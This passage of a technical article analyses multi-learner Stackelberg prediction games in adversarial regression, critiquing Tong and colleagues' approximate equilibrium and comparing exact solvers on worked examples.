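Theorem 2 still holds despite the mistake in Lemma 3, because ε can be made large enough to cover the missing cross terms. The true and approximate costs are both continuous, and the set Θ of allowed coefficients is closed and bounded, so the difference between the two costs has a largest value. Any ε at least that large makes the inequality true.

But this argument works for any continuous function. If we delete the penalty, the theorem still holds with a suitable ε, and the approximate game becomes ordinary least squares. It also holds, with another ε, if we reverse the penalty's sign so that learners get a reward for long coefficient vectors. The inequality is therefore no reason to prefer the penalty of Tong and colleagues over any other. Only the size of ε could justify that preference, and they never calculate it.

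They discard ε before looking for an equilibrium, on the grounds that a constant does not affect which coefficients are best. That is correct for the approximate game, but it leaves open how close this game is to the true one. The following table compares the two for five learners who all use the same coefficient:

| Coefficient θ | True cost, threat A | True cost, threat B | Approximate cost without ε, both threats |
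|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.25 | 5.88 | 7.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 2.82 | 4.42 |
| 1.2 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 6.18 |
| 1.6 | 4.51 | 1.62 | 16.58 |

The approximate cost is higher than the true cost at all four coefficients, by very different amounts. The coefficient 0.8 has the lowest approximate cost and the lowest true cost under threat A. Under threat B, the true cost is lowest at 1.6, where the approximate cost is highest. The approximation is too high at large coefficients mainly because the penalty grows with the fourth power of θ. The true loss on altered files can't grow like that, because the attacker stops once the predictions are on target.

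Against weak attackers, the approximate cost errs in the opposite direction. If λ is large and all learners use the same θ, the attack changes the loss on altered files by roughly

(2n‖θ‖²/λ)(Xθ − y)ᵀ(z − Xθ).

This effect shrinks in proportion to 1/λ but the penalty to 1/λ², so a weak enough attack increases the true loss by much more than the penalty. In the one-file counterexample with λ raised from 10 to 100, the attack increases the true loss by 0.0109, while the penalty is only 0.0008.

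For a model that fits perfectly, Xθ − y is zero and this leading effect disappears. Even then, the penalty is too small when several learners share the model. Take x = 1, y = 1, z = 3, λ = 100 and θ = 1. With one learner, the true loss under attack is 0.00039 and the penalty is 0.0004, which is very close. With five learners, the true loss is 0.0091 and the penalty is only 0.002. The attacker gains by moving the input in the same direction against all five learners' models, so their equal contributions add up. This makes the error about five times as large and the squared error about 25 times as large. The penalty in the theorem is only five times as large, because it squares each contribution before adding them.

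A useful approximation theorem would limit the error in both directions. Suppose the true cost always stayed within δ of the approximate cost plus some constant, whatever the learners chose. Then, at an equilibrium of the approximate game, no learner could lower its true cost by more than 2δ by changing only its own choice, because the change cannot lower its approximate cost and the error is at most δ both before and after it.

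An upper bound alone cannot provide this guarantee, and under threat A the guarantee would be nearly worthless anyway. In the table, the approximate cost exceeds the true cost by 4.04 at θ = 1.2 and by 12.07 at θ = 1.6. Whatever constant is subtracted from both differences, at least one remains 4.02 or more from zero, so δ must be at least 4.02 if Θ contains both coefficients. The theorem would then guarantee only that a learner could not lower its cost by more than about 8 by switching, yet none of the true costs under threat A in the table is above 4.51. The approximate equilibrium might still perform well against this attacker, but showing that would need separate evidence.

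### A bound without a hidden constant

If all learners use the same coefficients, there is a much simpler way to limit the damage. The attack then gives the target the weight w = n‖θ‖²/(λ + n‖θ‖²) in their predictions, and by convexity,

‖X*θ − y‖² ≤ (1 − w)‖Xθ − y‖² + w‖z − y‖².

Since w is at most n‖θ‖²/λ and 1 − w is at most 1, this is no more than ‖Xθ − y‖² + (n/λ)‖z − y‖²‖θ‖². Including the files that the attacker leaves alone gives a bound on each learner's expected cost:

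c(θ) ≤ ‖Xθ − y‖² + (βn/λ)‖z − y‖²‖θ‖².

The right side is the objective of ordinary ridge regression, with penalty

μ = βn‖z − y‖²/λ.

The bound contains no unknown constant and holds for every θ, so the set of allowed coefficients need not be bounded. A learner can minimise the bound with standard ridge software, and can set the penalty from what it knows about the attacker instead of choosing the penalty by cross-validation on clean data.

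Under threat A, the penalty is μ = 1 × 5 × 8/4 = 10. The ridge coefficient is 8/(5 + 10), or about 0.533, and the bound guarantees a loss of at most 8.73. The actual loss under attack is 1.12, compared with 4.51 if all five learners use least squares.

The difference between 8.73 and 1.12 has two sources. The convexity step adds exactly w(1 − w)‖Xθ − z‖², which here is 5.32, because it doesn't account for possible partial cancellation when the errors in the honest prediction and in the target have opposite signs. Replacing w and 1 − w with their simpler upper bounds adds the other 2.29.

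The result is good, but the guarantee is weak for such a strong attacker. The squared error of a weighted average of two values can't exceed the larger of their squared errors. For least squares, these errors are 0.2 for the honest predictions and 8 for the target, so its loss under threat A is at most 8, which is lower than the 8.73 guaranteed for ridge.

The bound becomes more useful when n‖θ‖²/λ is well below 1. If the attack cost in threat A were 100 instead of 4, the penalty would be 0.4 and the ridge coefficient 1.48. The guaranteed loss would be 1.15, far below 8. The actual loss would be 0.10, compared with 0.18 for least squares.

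However, minimising an upper bound does not always lower the true loss. Under threat B, the penalty is μ = 5 and the ridge coefficient is 0.8. The resulting loss of 2.82 is within the bound of 6.6 but well above the 1.62 of least squares.

The ridge bound also requires the learners to keep using the same model, which they may have no reason to do. If all five use 0.533 under threat A, one of them can cut its loss from 1.12 to 0.05 by switching to 0.8. So the shared ridge model is not an equilibrium of the true game under this threat, and the learners would need some agreement to keep using it.

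## Computing the equilibrium as one convex problem

In the approximate game, learner i chooses θᵢ to minimise

gᵢ = ‖Xθᵢ − y‖² + κΣⱼ(θⱼᵀθᵢ)², with κ = β‖z − y‖²/λ²,

where the sum runs over all n learners, including i. In the running example, κ is 8/16 = 0.5 under both threats. A learner who knew the others' models could easily minimise this cost. But the others are choosing at the same time, and their best choices depend on learner i's. There might be no set of models that are all best replies to one another, or there might be several. Tong and colleagues prove that there is exactly one, and that a learner can compute it without simulating the others.

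### At least one equilibrium

A game is symmetric if all players choose from the same set and swapping two players' choices swaps their costs. The approximate game is symmetric because the learners share the training data, the set Θ and the attack parameters. *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) shows that a symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players make the same choice if the set of choices is closed, bounded and convex and the players' utilities are continuous and quasiconcave. The negative of a convex cost is a quasiconcave utility, so the approximate game meets these conditions. The original game is also symmetric, but its costs are not convex and the theorem does not cover it.

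We can find the equilibrium of the running example by hand. Suppose that four learners use the coefficient t and the fifth looks for its best reply θ. Its cost is

5θ² − 16θ + 13 + 0.5(θ⁴ + 4t²θ²),

and setting the derivative to zero gives 2θ³ + (10 + 4t²)θ = 16. If the others ignore the feature (t = 0), the best reply is 1.23. If they use least squares (t = 1.6), it is 0.75. The reply changes continuously with t, so for some t in between it must equal t. This happens at t = 1, where the equation reads 2 + 14 = 16. If all five learners use θ = 1, none of them can lower its approximate cost by switching.

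### At most one equilibrium

In the example, the best reply falls as t rises, so it equals t at only one value of t. This rules out a second equilibrium in which all the learners use the same model, but not one in which, say, two learners use large coefficients and three use small ones.

Strict convexity of each learner's cost does not rule out multiple equilibria either. For example, suppose two people at positions a and b on a street want to meet, and each has the cost (a − b)². This cost is strictly convex in each person's own position, yet any point where they stand together is an equilibrium.

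Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved uniqueness under a stronger condition, which concerns all players together. Take the gradient of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice, and stack these gradients in one long column. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of this column with respect to everybody's choices. If u collects a change uᵢ for each player, the equilibrium is unique when

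uᵀJu > 0 for every nonzero u, at every point of the game.

In the street game, uᵀJu = 2(u₁ − u₂)². This is zero when both people walk the same distance in the same direction, and any two equilibria differ by such a move.

To see why the condition works, suppose a game had two equilibria and all players moved in a straight line from one to the other. At the start, no player gains by taking a small step along the line, so the slope of each player's cost is at least zero. At the end, no player gains by stepping back, so each slope is at most zero. The sum of the slopes therefore cannot have increased along the way. But this sum changes at the rate uᵀJu, which is always positive, so it must have increased, and this contradiction means the two equilibria cannot both exist.

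For the approximate game, Tong and colleagues work out the second derivatives and split J into four parts. Written out for a change u, their result is

uᵀJu = 2Σᵢ‖Xuᵢ‖² + 2κ(Q + S + T), where

Q = Σᵢ[4(θᵢᵀuᵢ)² + ‖θᵢ‖²‖uᵢ‖²],

S = ‖Σᵢθᵢuᵢᵀ‖²,

T = Σ(θⱼᵀuᵢ + θᵢᵀuⱼ)², summed over all pairs of different learners.

Q, S and T are sums of squares, so they can't be negative. Tong and colleagues assume that the columns of X are linearly independent, so the remaining part, Σᵢ‖Xuᵢ‖², is positive for every nonzero u. Rosen's condition therefore holds, and the game has only one equilibrium. Since at least one equilibrium has identical models, the models in this one must be identical.

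The proof does not need the assumption about X if κ is positive. Q contains the term ‖θᵢ‖²‖uᵢ‖². Along a straight line between two different sets of models, at least one learner's model changes, and for that learner the term is zero at most once, where its coefficients are all zero. The sum of the slopes therefore still increases along the line, so the approximate game has a single equilibrium even when there are more features than files and least squares has infinitely many solutions.

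In *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) study games with polynomial payoffs. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a game is monotone, which is Rosen's condition with "at least zero" in place of "positive", once some player's payoff has degree three or more in that player's own choice. The learners' costs have degree four, which is within this range. Leon and colleagues suggest having a computer search for a way to write the relevant expression as a sum of squares, allowing more complicated squares at each stage. In the learners' game the squares are easy to find, and Tong and colleagues' proof amounts to such a sum of squares, found by hand.

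### From n problems to one

Since all learners use the same coefficients in equilibrium, we can find them from one learner's condition for a minimum. The gradient of learner i's cost with respect to θᵢ is

2Xᵀ(Xθᵢ − y) + κ[4‖θᵢ‖²θᵢ + 2Σ(θⱼᵀθᵢ)θⱼ],

where the sum now leaves out i. Setting every model equal to θ turns each of the n − 1 terms of the sum into ‖θ‖²θ, and the gradient becomes

2Xᵀ(Xθ − y) + 2κ(n + 1)‖θ‖²θ.

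This is also the gradient of a function of θ alone, because ‖θ‖⁴ has the gradient 4‖θ‖²θ. The equilibrium model θ* is therefore the solution of

min over θ in Θ of ‖Xθ − y‖² + c‖θ‖⁴, with c = κ(n + 1)/2 = β(n + 1)‖z − y‖²/(2λ²).

This is the convex problem in Theorem 5 of Tong and colleagues. They also cover the case where θ* lies on the boundary of Θ, where the gradient need not be zero. The condition is then that the cost does not fall in any direction that stays inside Θ, and this condition is again the same for the game and the convex problem.

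We have to differentiate before setting the models equal, because each learner controls only its own coefficients and takes the others' models as fixed. If we set the models equal first, we get the penalty κn‖θ‖⁴, which describes all learners changing their models together.

The factor (n + 1)/2 also follows from a potential function, which changes by exactly as much as a learner's own cost when only that learner changes its model. The potential is the sum of all the learners' squared losses, κ‖θᵢ‖⁴ for every learner, and κ(θⱼᵀθᵢ)² for every pair of learners, counting each pair once. Its matrix of second derivatives is J, so it is strictly convex, and its only minimum is the equilibrium. Five learners have five fourth powers and ten pairs. If they all use the same θ, these terms add up to 15κ‖θ‖⁴, or 3κ‖θ‖⁴ per learner, and 3 is (5 + 1)/2.

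In the running example, c = 0.5 × 6/2 = 1.5. The problem is to minimise 5θ² − 16θ + 13 + 1.5θ⁴. The derivative, 10θ − 16 + 6θ³, is zero at θ = 1, the value found above from the best replies.

### A ridge model in disguise

If θ* lies inside Θ, we can set the gradient of the convex problem to zero and divide by 2:

(XᵀX + 2c‖θ*‖²I)θ* = Xᵀy.

Ridge regression with penalty μ solves (XᵀX + μI)θ = Xᵀy. The equilibrium model is therefore a ridge model, with

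μ = 2c‖θ*‖².

In the running example, μ = 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3, and the ridge coefficient 8/(5 + 3) is indeed 1.

So ridge regression with a suitable penalty can produce any model that the game produces. The game sets that penalty differently, according to the attacker and the size of the fitted coefficients. The fourth-power term acts like a ridge penalty that rises as the coefficients grow.

With several features, the equilibrium model also shrinks coefficients unevenly, as ridge regression does. Suppose that XᵀX has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and that least squares gives both features a coefficient of 1. If c is 2.4, the equilibrium penalty is μ = 3, and the coefficients become 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75 and 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. These coefficients are consistent with the penalty, since 2 × 2.4 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = 3. The learner shrinks the second coefficient more because that feature varies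 less in the training data, so shrinking its coefficient reduces accuracy there only slightly. The difference in shrinkage doesn't depend on how easily the attacker can change each feature, since the model uses the same λ for all features.

The ridge identity fails when the boundary of Θ restricts the learners' choice. If the learners in the running example could use no coefficient above 0.5, they would all choose 0.5. A ridge penalty of 11 also gives that coefficient, but 2cθ² would be only 0.75.

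### Searching for the penalty

The formula for μ contains θ*, which we don't know yet. But we can guess μ, compute the ridge model θ(μ), and compare 2c‖θ(μ)‖² with the guess. If 2c‖θ(μ)‖² is larger, the guess is too small, and if it is smaller, the guess is too large.

The search can't end at the wrong answer, because exactly one μ passes the check. Rotate the features so that XᵀX has only its eigenvalues α₁, …, α_d on the diagonal, and let vₖ be the entries of Xᵀy after the same rotation. Then

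‖θ(μ)‖² = Σₖ vₖ²/(αₖ + μ)².

Every nonzero term gets smaller as μ grows, so 2c‖θ(μ)‖² falls while the guess rises, and the two can meet only once. They do meet, because at μ = 0 the guess is the smaller of the two, and at μ = 2c‖θ(0)‖² it is at least as large. (If Xᵀy is zero, the solution is simply θ = 0.)

In the running example, least squares gives θ(0) = 1.6, so μ lies between 0 and 3 × 2.56 = 7.68. We can halve this interval again and again:

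| Guess μ | Ridge coefficient 8/(5 + μ) | 2cθ(μ)² | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.84 | 0.905 | 2.46 | too large |
| 1.92 | 1.156 | 4.01 | too small |
| 2.88 | 1.015 | 3.09 | too small |
| 3.36 | 0.957 | 2.75 | too large |

After twenty halvings, the interval is less than 0.00001 wide. A learner needs to compute the eigenvalues only once. After that, each guess takes about as many operations as there are features.

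Researchers in numerical optimisation have studied the same problem because it comes up at every step of some variants of Newton's method. In *On the p-regularized trust region subproblem*, Hsia, Sheu and Yuan (2014) minimise a quadratic function plus (σ/p)‖x‖ᵖ. With p = 4 and σ = 2c, this function is half the learners' objective, apart from a constant. They prove that the ridge-type equation identifies the global minimum even if the quadratic part curves downwards in some directions, as long as the matrix in the equation (here XᵀX + μI) has no negative eigenvalue. When the quadratic part does curve downwards, there may also be one local minimum that is not global. This cannot happen in regression because XᵀX never has a negative eigenvalue.

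Cartis, Gould and Toint derived one-variable equations of this kind for penalised least squares in 2008 and proposed fast Newton-like methods for solving them. A learner doesn't have to program the search, because the optimisation library GALAHAD has a routine that computes lower and upper bounds on the penalty and then searches for it. The routine accepts any power p from 2 upwards, so setting p = 4 and σ = 2c gives the equilibrium model.

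### What a learner needs to know

A learner can set up the problem from X, y and the constant c alone. Tong and colleagues stress that the computation takes no longer with more learners, because n only changes c. The learner does not need the full list of targets, since c depends on them only through the sum ‖z − y‖². The model is therefore the same whether the attacker wants all scores two points higher or two points lower.

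The attack share β and the attack cost λ affect the learners' choice only through the ratio β/λ². This ratio is 1/16 under both threats, so the learners choose θ = 1. They would choose the same model against an attacker who alters one file in a hundred and has an attack cost of 0.4, because 0.01/0.16 is also 1/16.

Errors in c have a limited effect on the equilibrium. With one feature, raising c by 1 per cent lowers the equilibrium coefficient by μ/(α + 3μ) per cent, where α is the single entry of XᵀX, and this is always less than a third of a per cent. In the running example it is 3/14, or about 0.21 per cent. A learner who believes there are ten learners instead of five would choose 0.87 instead of 1. The attack cost needs more care than the other parameters because c contains its square.

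The learners must still agree on c, or their separate calculations will not lead to the equilibrium of one common game. They may instead be able to find it by trial and error without knowing c, depending on how they adjust. Rosen showed that under a strict form of the condition above, players reach the equilibrium if each keeps moving gradually in the direction that improves its own payoff. In the approximate game, learners who take turns to retrain also reach it, because every improvement lowers the potential.

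If all the learners retrain at once, they may never reach the equilibrium. Suppose a hundred learners face the attacker of the running example and start with least squares. Each assumes the others will keep their coefficient of 1.6 and cuts its own to 0.06. In the next round, each responds to the others' small coefficients by raising its own to 1.21. The coefficients then drop to 0.10, rise to 1.16, and keep alternating between high and low values without settling at the equilibrium value of 0.48. Solving the convex problem avoids this oscillation.

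### Choosing separately and choosing together

Suppose an industry association chose the models for all n learners to minimise their total approximate cost. Each squared overlap (θⱼᵀθᵢ)² appears in two learners' costs, so the association would count it twice, while a learner choosing alone counts only the term in its own cost. In the approximate game, a learner's large coefficients help the attacker against everybody, but the learner ignores the harm to the others, which economists call an externality.

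The association does best by giving all the learners the same model, even though the penalty increases with overlap. For example, if two learners use the coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1), each model overlaps only with itself, and the squared overlaps sum to 1 + 1 = 2. If both use the average (0.5, 0.5), all four overlaps are 0.5, and their squares sum to 1. Averaging shortens the coefficient vectors, and this outweighs the greater similarity. The same is true for any number of models. Averaging also never raises the total squared loss, because that loss is convex.

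The association would therefore give everybody the θ that minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + κn‖θ‖⁴.

The only difference from the equilibrium problem is that n replaces (n + 1)/2. For the running example, the two choices compare as follows as the number of learners grows:

| Learners n | Coefficient chosen separately | Coefficient chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
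| 100 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Both columns fall towards zero, because attacking more learners is more worthwhile for the attacker. With a hundred learners, the separately chosen model has a loss of 6.47 on untouched files, compared with 0.2 for least squares.

The gap between the columns stays moderate. The separate penalty is always more than half the joint one, so with one feature the joint coefficient stays above 79 per cent of the separate one. Cooperation also lowers the approximate cost per learner only slightly, from 4.50 to 4.29 with five learners and from 9.13 to 8.68 with a hundred.

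Even so, the joint choice would need enforcement. If all five learners use 0.89, one of them can lower its approximate cost by 0.22 by switching to 1.04. This raises the cost of each of the other four by 0.12, or 0.46 in total.

In the true game, a learner that scales down its coefficients can raise the other learners' losses, as happened when one learner switched from 1.6 to 0.8 under threat A. If all five learners use θ = 1 and one cuts its coefficient to 0.89, the true loss of each of the others rises from 0.89 to 0.94. The approximate cost cannot capture this effect, because its penalty always falls when another learner scales down its coefficients.

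## Solving the game exactly, without the bound

With a single learner and an attacker who alters every file, no upper bound is necessary. The learner's loss is the non-convex ratio

‖λ(Xθ − y) + ‖θ‖²(z − y)‖² / (λ + ‖θ‖²)²,

and since 2020 several papers have shown how to find its lowest value.

Their methods also apply to n learners who agree to use one model, because the group's problem is the one-learner problem with an attack cost of λ/n. For the five learners of threat A (β = 1, λ = 4), this cost is 0.8.

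Their loss has two local minima. The lower one is at θ = 0.747, with a loss of 0.011, and the other is at θ = −1.37, with a loss of 0.254. A learner at the second minimum predicts −1.37 and −2.75 for the two files, far from the true scores of 2 and 3, but the attacker then raises these predictions to 2.40 and 2.70, which are close to the true scores. Gradient descent started at θ = −1 converges to this second minimum. Naveiro and Ríos Insua use gradient descent for the one-learner game. On wine data with 11 features, it converged from all 20 random starting points, and training took about 132 seconds, but they have no guarantee that it finds the global minimum.

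### From thirty programs to one

Bishop and colleagues were the first to guarantee a global solution. They guess a loss L and check whether any model can achieve it. If N is the numerator of the ratio and D is its denominator, which is always positive, then N/D is at most L exactly when N − L·D is at most zero. So the learner minimises N − L·D over all θ. If the minimum is positive, the guess was too low. Otherwise, L is achievable and the learner can try a lower value.

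The search starts with the interval from 0 to ‖y‖², the loss when all coefficients are zero. In the running example ‖y‖² is 13, so 24 halvings determine the lowest loss to within a millionth.

Each guess still requires minimising a non-convex function, because N and D contain fourth powers of θ. Bishop and colleagues introduce an extra variable for ‖θ‖², which makes both N and D quadratic. The only constraint is the quadratic equation linking the new variable to θ, so they can use a theorem called the S-lemma. Under mild conditions, a quadratic function is nonnegative wherever a second one is zero if and only if adding some multiple of the second makes the first nonnegative everywhere. A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Each guess therefore becomes a semidefinite program, a convex problem with this kind of matrix constraint.

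They tested the method on the medical costs of 1,338 insurance customers who falsify their details to get a lower quote. When customers wanted to lower the predicted cost by $300 and falsifying their details was fairly difficult, the exact solution was on average at least $120 more accurate than ridge regression. A solver that guarantees only a local optimum gave erratic results on the same data.

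The method is slow because it has to solve about 30 semidefinite programs in practice. In 2021, Wang and colleagues noticed that guessing L is unnecessary. If L becomes a variable of the program, a single semidefinite program finds the largest L that no model can beat, which is the lowest loss. They then rotated the coordinates to split the one large matrix condition into a small inequality for each coordinate. This gives a second-order cone program, which standard software solves much faster.

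With 1,000 samples and 2,000 features, the repeated programs took over two hours, the single semidefinite program took three minutes and the cone program took 0.37 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that the cone program is more than 20,000 times faster than the repeated programs, but this leaves out the 0.41 seconds needed to compute the eigenvalues for the rotation. With that time included, the speed-up is about 9,700 times.

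### Least squares on a sphere

For large problems, computing those eigenvalues becomes the bottleneck. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoid it with a change of variables. In place of θ, they use a column a and a number b:

a = 2√λ θ / (‖θ‖² + λ), b = (‖θ‖² − λ) / (‖θ‖² + λ).

The values a and b satisfy ‖a‖² + b² = 1, because 4λ‖θ‖² + (‖θ‖² − λ)² = (‖θ‖² + λ)². So every model corresponds to a point on the unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions. The zero model is at the south pole, where b = −1. As the coefficients grow, the point moves towards the north pole, b = 1, which no finite model reaches. We can recover the model from its point using θ = √λ a/(1 − b).

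The change of variables helps because it removes the denominator. The attacker's weight w equals (1 + b)/2, and the prediction after the attack becomes

X*θ = (√λ/2)Xa + ((1 + b)/2)z.

This is linear in a and b. The learner's loss is therefore

‖(√λ/2)Xa + (b/2)z − (y − z/2)‖²,

an ordinary least-squares problem with one extra unknown, except that the solution has to lie on the sphere. For threat A with a shared model, the problem is to minimise

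(0.447a + 2b)² + (0.894a + 2.5b − 0.5)² subject to a² + b² = 1.

The lowest point is at a = 0.984 and b = −0.178, which translates back to θ = 0.747.

Wang and colleagues have to assume that a best model exists, but one may not exist if the lowest point is the north pole. Suppose the attacker wants the true scores, so that z = y, and no linear model fits the data perfectly. The learner can then bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by making its coefficients ever larger, because the attacker will correct the predictions.

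### Why the sphere causes no trouble

A sphere is not convex, since the midpoint between two of its points lies inside it, not on it. A least-squares problem on a sphere can therefore have a local minimum that isn't global, such as the one at θ = −1.37. A simple test distinguishes such a minimum from a global one.

Write r for the point (a, b) and expand the loss as rᵀHr + 2gᵀr + p, where the matrix H, the column g and the constant p come from the data. On the sphere, ‖r‖² − 1 is zero, so adding τ(‖r‖² − 1) to the loss changes nothing there, whatever the number τ. Away from the sphere it does change the function, and its curvature now depends on H + τI. Suppose we find a τ and a point r on the sphere such that

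(H + τI)r = −g, and H + τI has no negative eigenvalue.

The second condition makes the new function convex over the whole space, and the first makes its gradient zero at r, so r minimises it everywhere. The new function equals the loss on the sphere, so no other model on the sphere has a lower loss than r.

In the example, the smallest eigenvalue of H is 0.040. The point for θ = 0.747 satisfies the equation with τ = 0.021 and passes the test. The point for θ = −1.37 also satisfies the equation, but with τ = −0.102, so H + τI has a negative eigenvalue.

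A global minimum always has a τ that passes the test, and finding it is much like finding the ridge penalty in the convex problem. The solution of the equation gets shorter as τ grows over the range where H + τI has only positive eigenvalues, so the learner can adjust τ until the length is 1. In a degenerate case, the length stays below 1 throughout this range and the solver needs an extra step. For large data sets, the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues uses LTRSR, a solver that works in a small subspace and enlarges it step by step. LTRSR uses the data matrix only to multiply vectors, so it runs faster when most of the matrix's entries are zero.

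### A newer solver and a gap in its proof

Wei and colleagues solve the same sphere problem with ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. Their method keeps two copies of r. In each round, it solves a system of linear equations to find a first copy that makes the loss small while staying near the second. It then moves the second copy to the nearest suitable point on the sphere by rescaling a column to length 1. A third column accumulates the difference between the copies and pushes them together in later rounds. The matrix of the linear system never changes, so the method can factorise it once and reuse the factors.

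They tested it on 1,599 red wines, 372 residential buildings, 1,338 insurance customers and 52,397 blog posts, and on artificial data. On the wine, building and insurance data, they compared its losses with the cone program's. The largest relative difference was 0.008 per cent, on the insurance data.

The speed depends heavily on how many entries of the data matrix are nonzero. These are their times in seconds for 15,000 artificial samples with 30,000 features:

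| Average nonzero features per sample | Cone program | LTRSR | ADMM with factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 516 | 6.5 | 62.8 |
| 30 | 467 | 1.1 | 26.2 |
| 3 | 342 | 1.3 | 0.684 |

In the last row, the new solver is about 500 times as fast as the cone program and twice as fast as LTRSR. In the other two rows, the older LTRSR is much faster, as it was at every other problem size tested with these two densities. Even with three nonzero features per sample, LTRSR took 2.8 seconds and ADMM 9.0 when there were 90,000 samples. An email with 100 different words, scored on a vocabulary of 30,000, falls between the first two rows in density, so LTRSR would probably be faster for a spam filter. For a problem with ten or eleven features, like those of Tong and colleagues, any of these solvers is fast enough.

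Wei and colleagues' proof that their method is globally optimal has a gap. They show that the method approaches a point satisfying (H + τI)r = −g on the sphere and conclude that such a point must be a global minimum, but they leave out the condition on the eigenvalues. The shared-model problem for threat A is a counterexample. With their penalty parameter set to 50, a starting point of a = −1 and b = 0, and no accumulated disagreement, the method settles at the local minimum θ = −1.37, which is not the global one.

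Their experiments show no such failure, and a learner can guard against it with little computation. Once the method stops at a point r, the learner can compute τ = −rᵀ(Hr + g) and check the eigenvalue condition. If the check fails, the learner can restart from another point or use LTRSR.

### The best shared model and its dangers

The exact solution for threat A appears much better than either alternative. With θ = 0.747, the five learners have a loss of 0.011 under attack, compared with 4.51 for least squares and 0.89 for the equilibrium model θ* = 1 of the approximate game.

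Like the earlier coefficient of 0.8, it produces predictions that are far too low and depends on the attacker to correct them. The attack raises them from 0.75 and 1.49 to 2.08 and 2.93, close to the true scores of 2 and 3.

The exact solution assumes that the attacker alters every file. If the attacker alters none, the shared model's loss is 3.84, compared with 0.2 for least squares. The shared model beats least squares only if the attacker alters more than about 45 per cent of the files.

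An attack in the opposite direction from the one the learners expected is worse. If the attacker wants scores two points too low instead of two points too high, the learners' loss is 5.35, compared with 4.80 for least squares. The learners also do worse than least squares when the attacker is weaker than expected. If the attack cost is 40 instead of 4, their loss is 2.72, compared with 0.44 for least squares.

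Any method that minimises the exact loss has this problem, because it fits the model to assumptions about the attacker. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a verified training set that includes what each data provider wants, which may be impossible to know in advance. The approximate game does not use the direction of the attack, so its equilibrium model is less accurate when the assumptions are right but less dependent on them.

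### Attacks on only some of the files

The exact solvers assume β = 1. With a smaller attack share, the learner's cost also includes the loss on untouched files. In the new variables, the prediction for an untouched file is √λ Xa/(1 − b). This puts the denominator back into the cost, so the problem is no longer least squares on a sphere.

A small extension of the method still works for a shared model. If we fix the length of θ, we also fix the attacker's weight w, and the cost

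β‖(1 − w)Xθ + wz − y‖² + (1 − β)‖Xθ − y‖²

is quadratic in θ. Minimising it over all θ of the given length is again a least-squares problem on a sphere, which the learner can solve globally with the test above. It then only has to try different lengths on a fine grid and keep the best result.

For threat B (β = 0.25, λ = 2), the best shared model is θ = 1.46, with a cost of 1.56 per learner. This is close to least squares, which has a coefficient of 1.6 and a cost of 1.62. The approximate game gives the same result for threats A and B, but their best shared models are very different.

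### Learners who choose for themselves

None of the results so far apply to learners who each pursue their own interest. Tong and colleagues prove that the approximate game has a unique equilibrium, but not that the exact game does. No published work appears to solve the exact game with several such learners.

The sphere solvers can still compute a learner's exact best reply when the attacker alters every file and the other learners have already chosen their models. Learner i's prediction after the attack is then (pᵢ + sᵢz)/(1 + sᵢ), where pᵢ is its prediction on files altered to deceive only the others and sᵢ = θᵢᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹θᵢ. If we write θᵢ = A₋ᵢ^(1/2)φ, then sᵢ = ‖φ‖² and pᵢ is linear in φ, so this is the one-learner problem with an attack cost of 1 and a different data matrix. Computing each learner's best reply lets us check a proposed equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium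 exists or that learners who keep replying to one another will reach it.

Under threat A, the exact game has an equilibrium in which all five learners use θ = 0.748. This model is almost the same as the best shared model, because learners have hardly anything to gain by deviating when the loss is 0.011.

It is not the only equilibrium. Suppose the set Θ of allowed coefficients runs from −5 to 5. If four learners use θ = −1.36, the fifth can do no better than −1.36, and all five have a loss of 0.255. The uniqueness theorem therefore does not hold for the exact game, and learners could get stuck in the worse equilibrium or each aim for a different one. This second equilibrium depends on the limits of Θ. If coefficients above about 9 were allowed, a learner could cut its loss to 0.02 by switching to one near 10.6.

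Threat B shows a different problem. Here the exact game has an equilibrium at θ = 1.08, fairly close to the approximate equilibrium at 1. The learners would all prefer to be elsewhere:

| All five learners use | Coefficient θ | True cost per learner, threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Best shared model | 1.46 | 1.56 |
| Least squares | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| Selfish equilibrium | 1.08 | 1.96 |

So when all five learners defend themselves as well as they can, each does worse than if none had defended itself. If they start from the best shared model, one learner can lower its cost from 1.56 to 1.22 by cutting its coefficient to 1.23. But the attacker responds by changing the files further, which raises the cost of each of the other four to 1.71. The other four then have reason to cut their coefficients too.

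In the approximate game, selfish learners shrink their coefficients less than an industry association would want. In the true game under threat B, they shrink them too much by the association's standard. An association that relied on the approximate game would therefore push its members to shrink their coefficients more when they should shrink them less.

More general research on games with several leaders and one follower gives little reason to expect a simple theory. Morri and colleagues study a game with two leaders that has a continuum of equilibria. The equilibria in which both leaders act alike are unstable and give lower rewards than some in which the leaders keep a certain distance apart.

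*Learning Correlated Stackelberg Equilibrium in General-Sum Multi-Leader-Single-Follower Games* (2022) proves that approximate equilibria exist in a weaker sense. Each leader repeatedly chooses from a finite list of actions, giving more probability to actions with low past losses. Over time, no leader could have done much better on average by sticking to any one action. The result is a correlated equilibrium, which is a joint probability distribution over everybody's actions. For the learners, this would mean that their models are drawn jointly at random, so the equilibrium need not give each organisation a single model to use.

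## Testing the claim that the equilibrium is a robust optimum

The approximate game rests on an upper bound that can be far from the true loss, so solving it exactly does not show that the equilibrium model θ* holds up under attack. Tong and colleagues offer a separate argument. Their Theorem 6 states that θ* also solves the robust optimisation problem

min over θ in Θ of [ max over Δ in U of ‖y − (X + Δ)θ‖² ],

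in which an imaginary adversary changes the inputs by Δ to make the learner's error as large as possible. If the theorem were true, θ* would come with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how well the approximate game matches the true one.

### An uncertainty set that moves with the model

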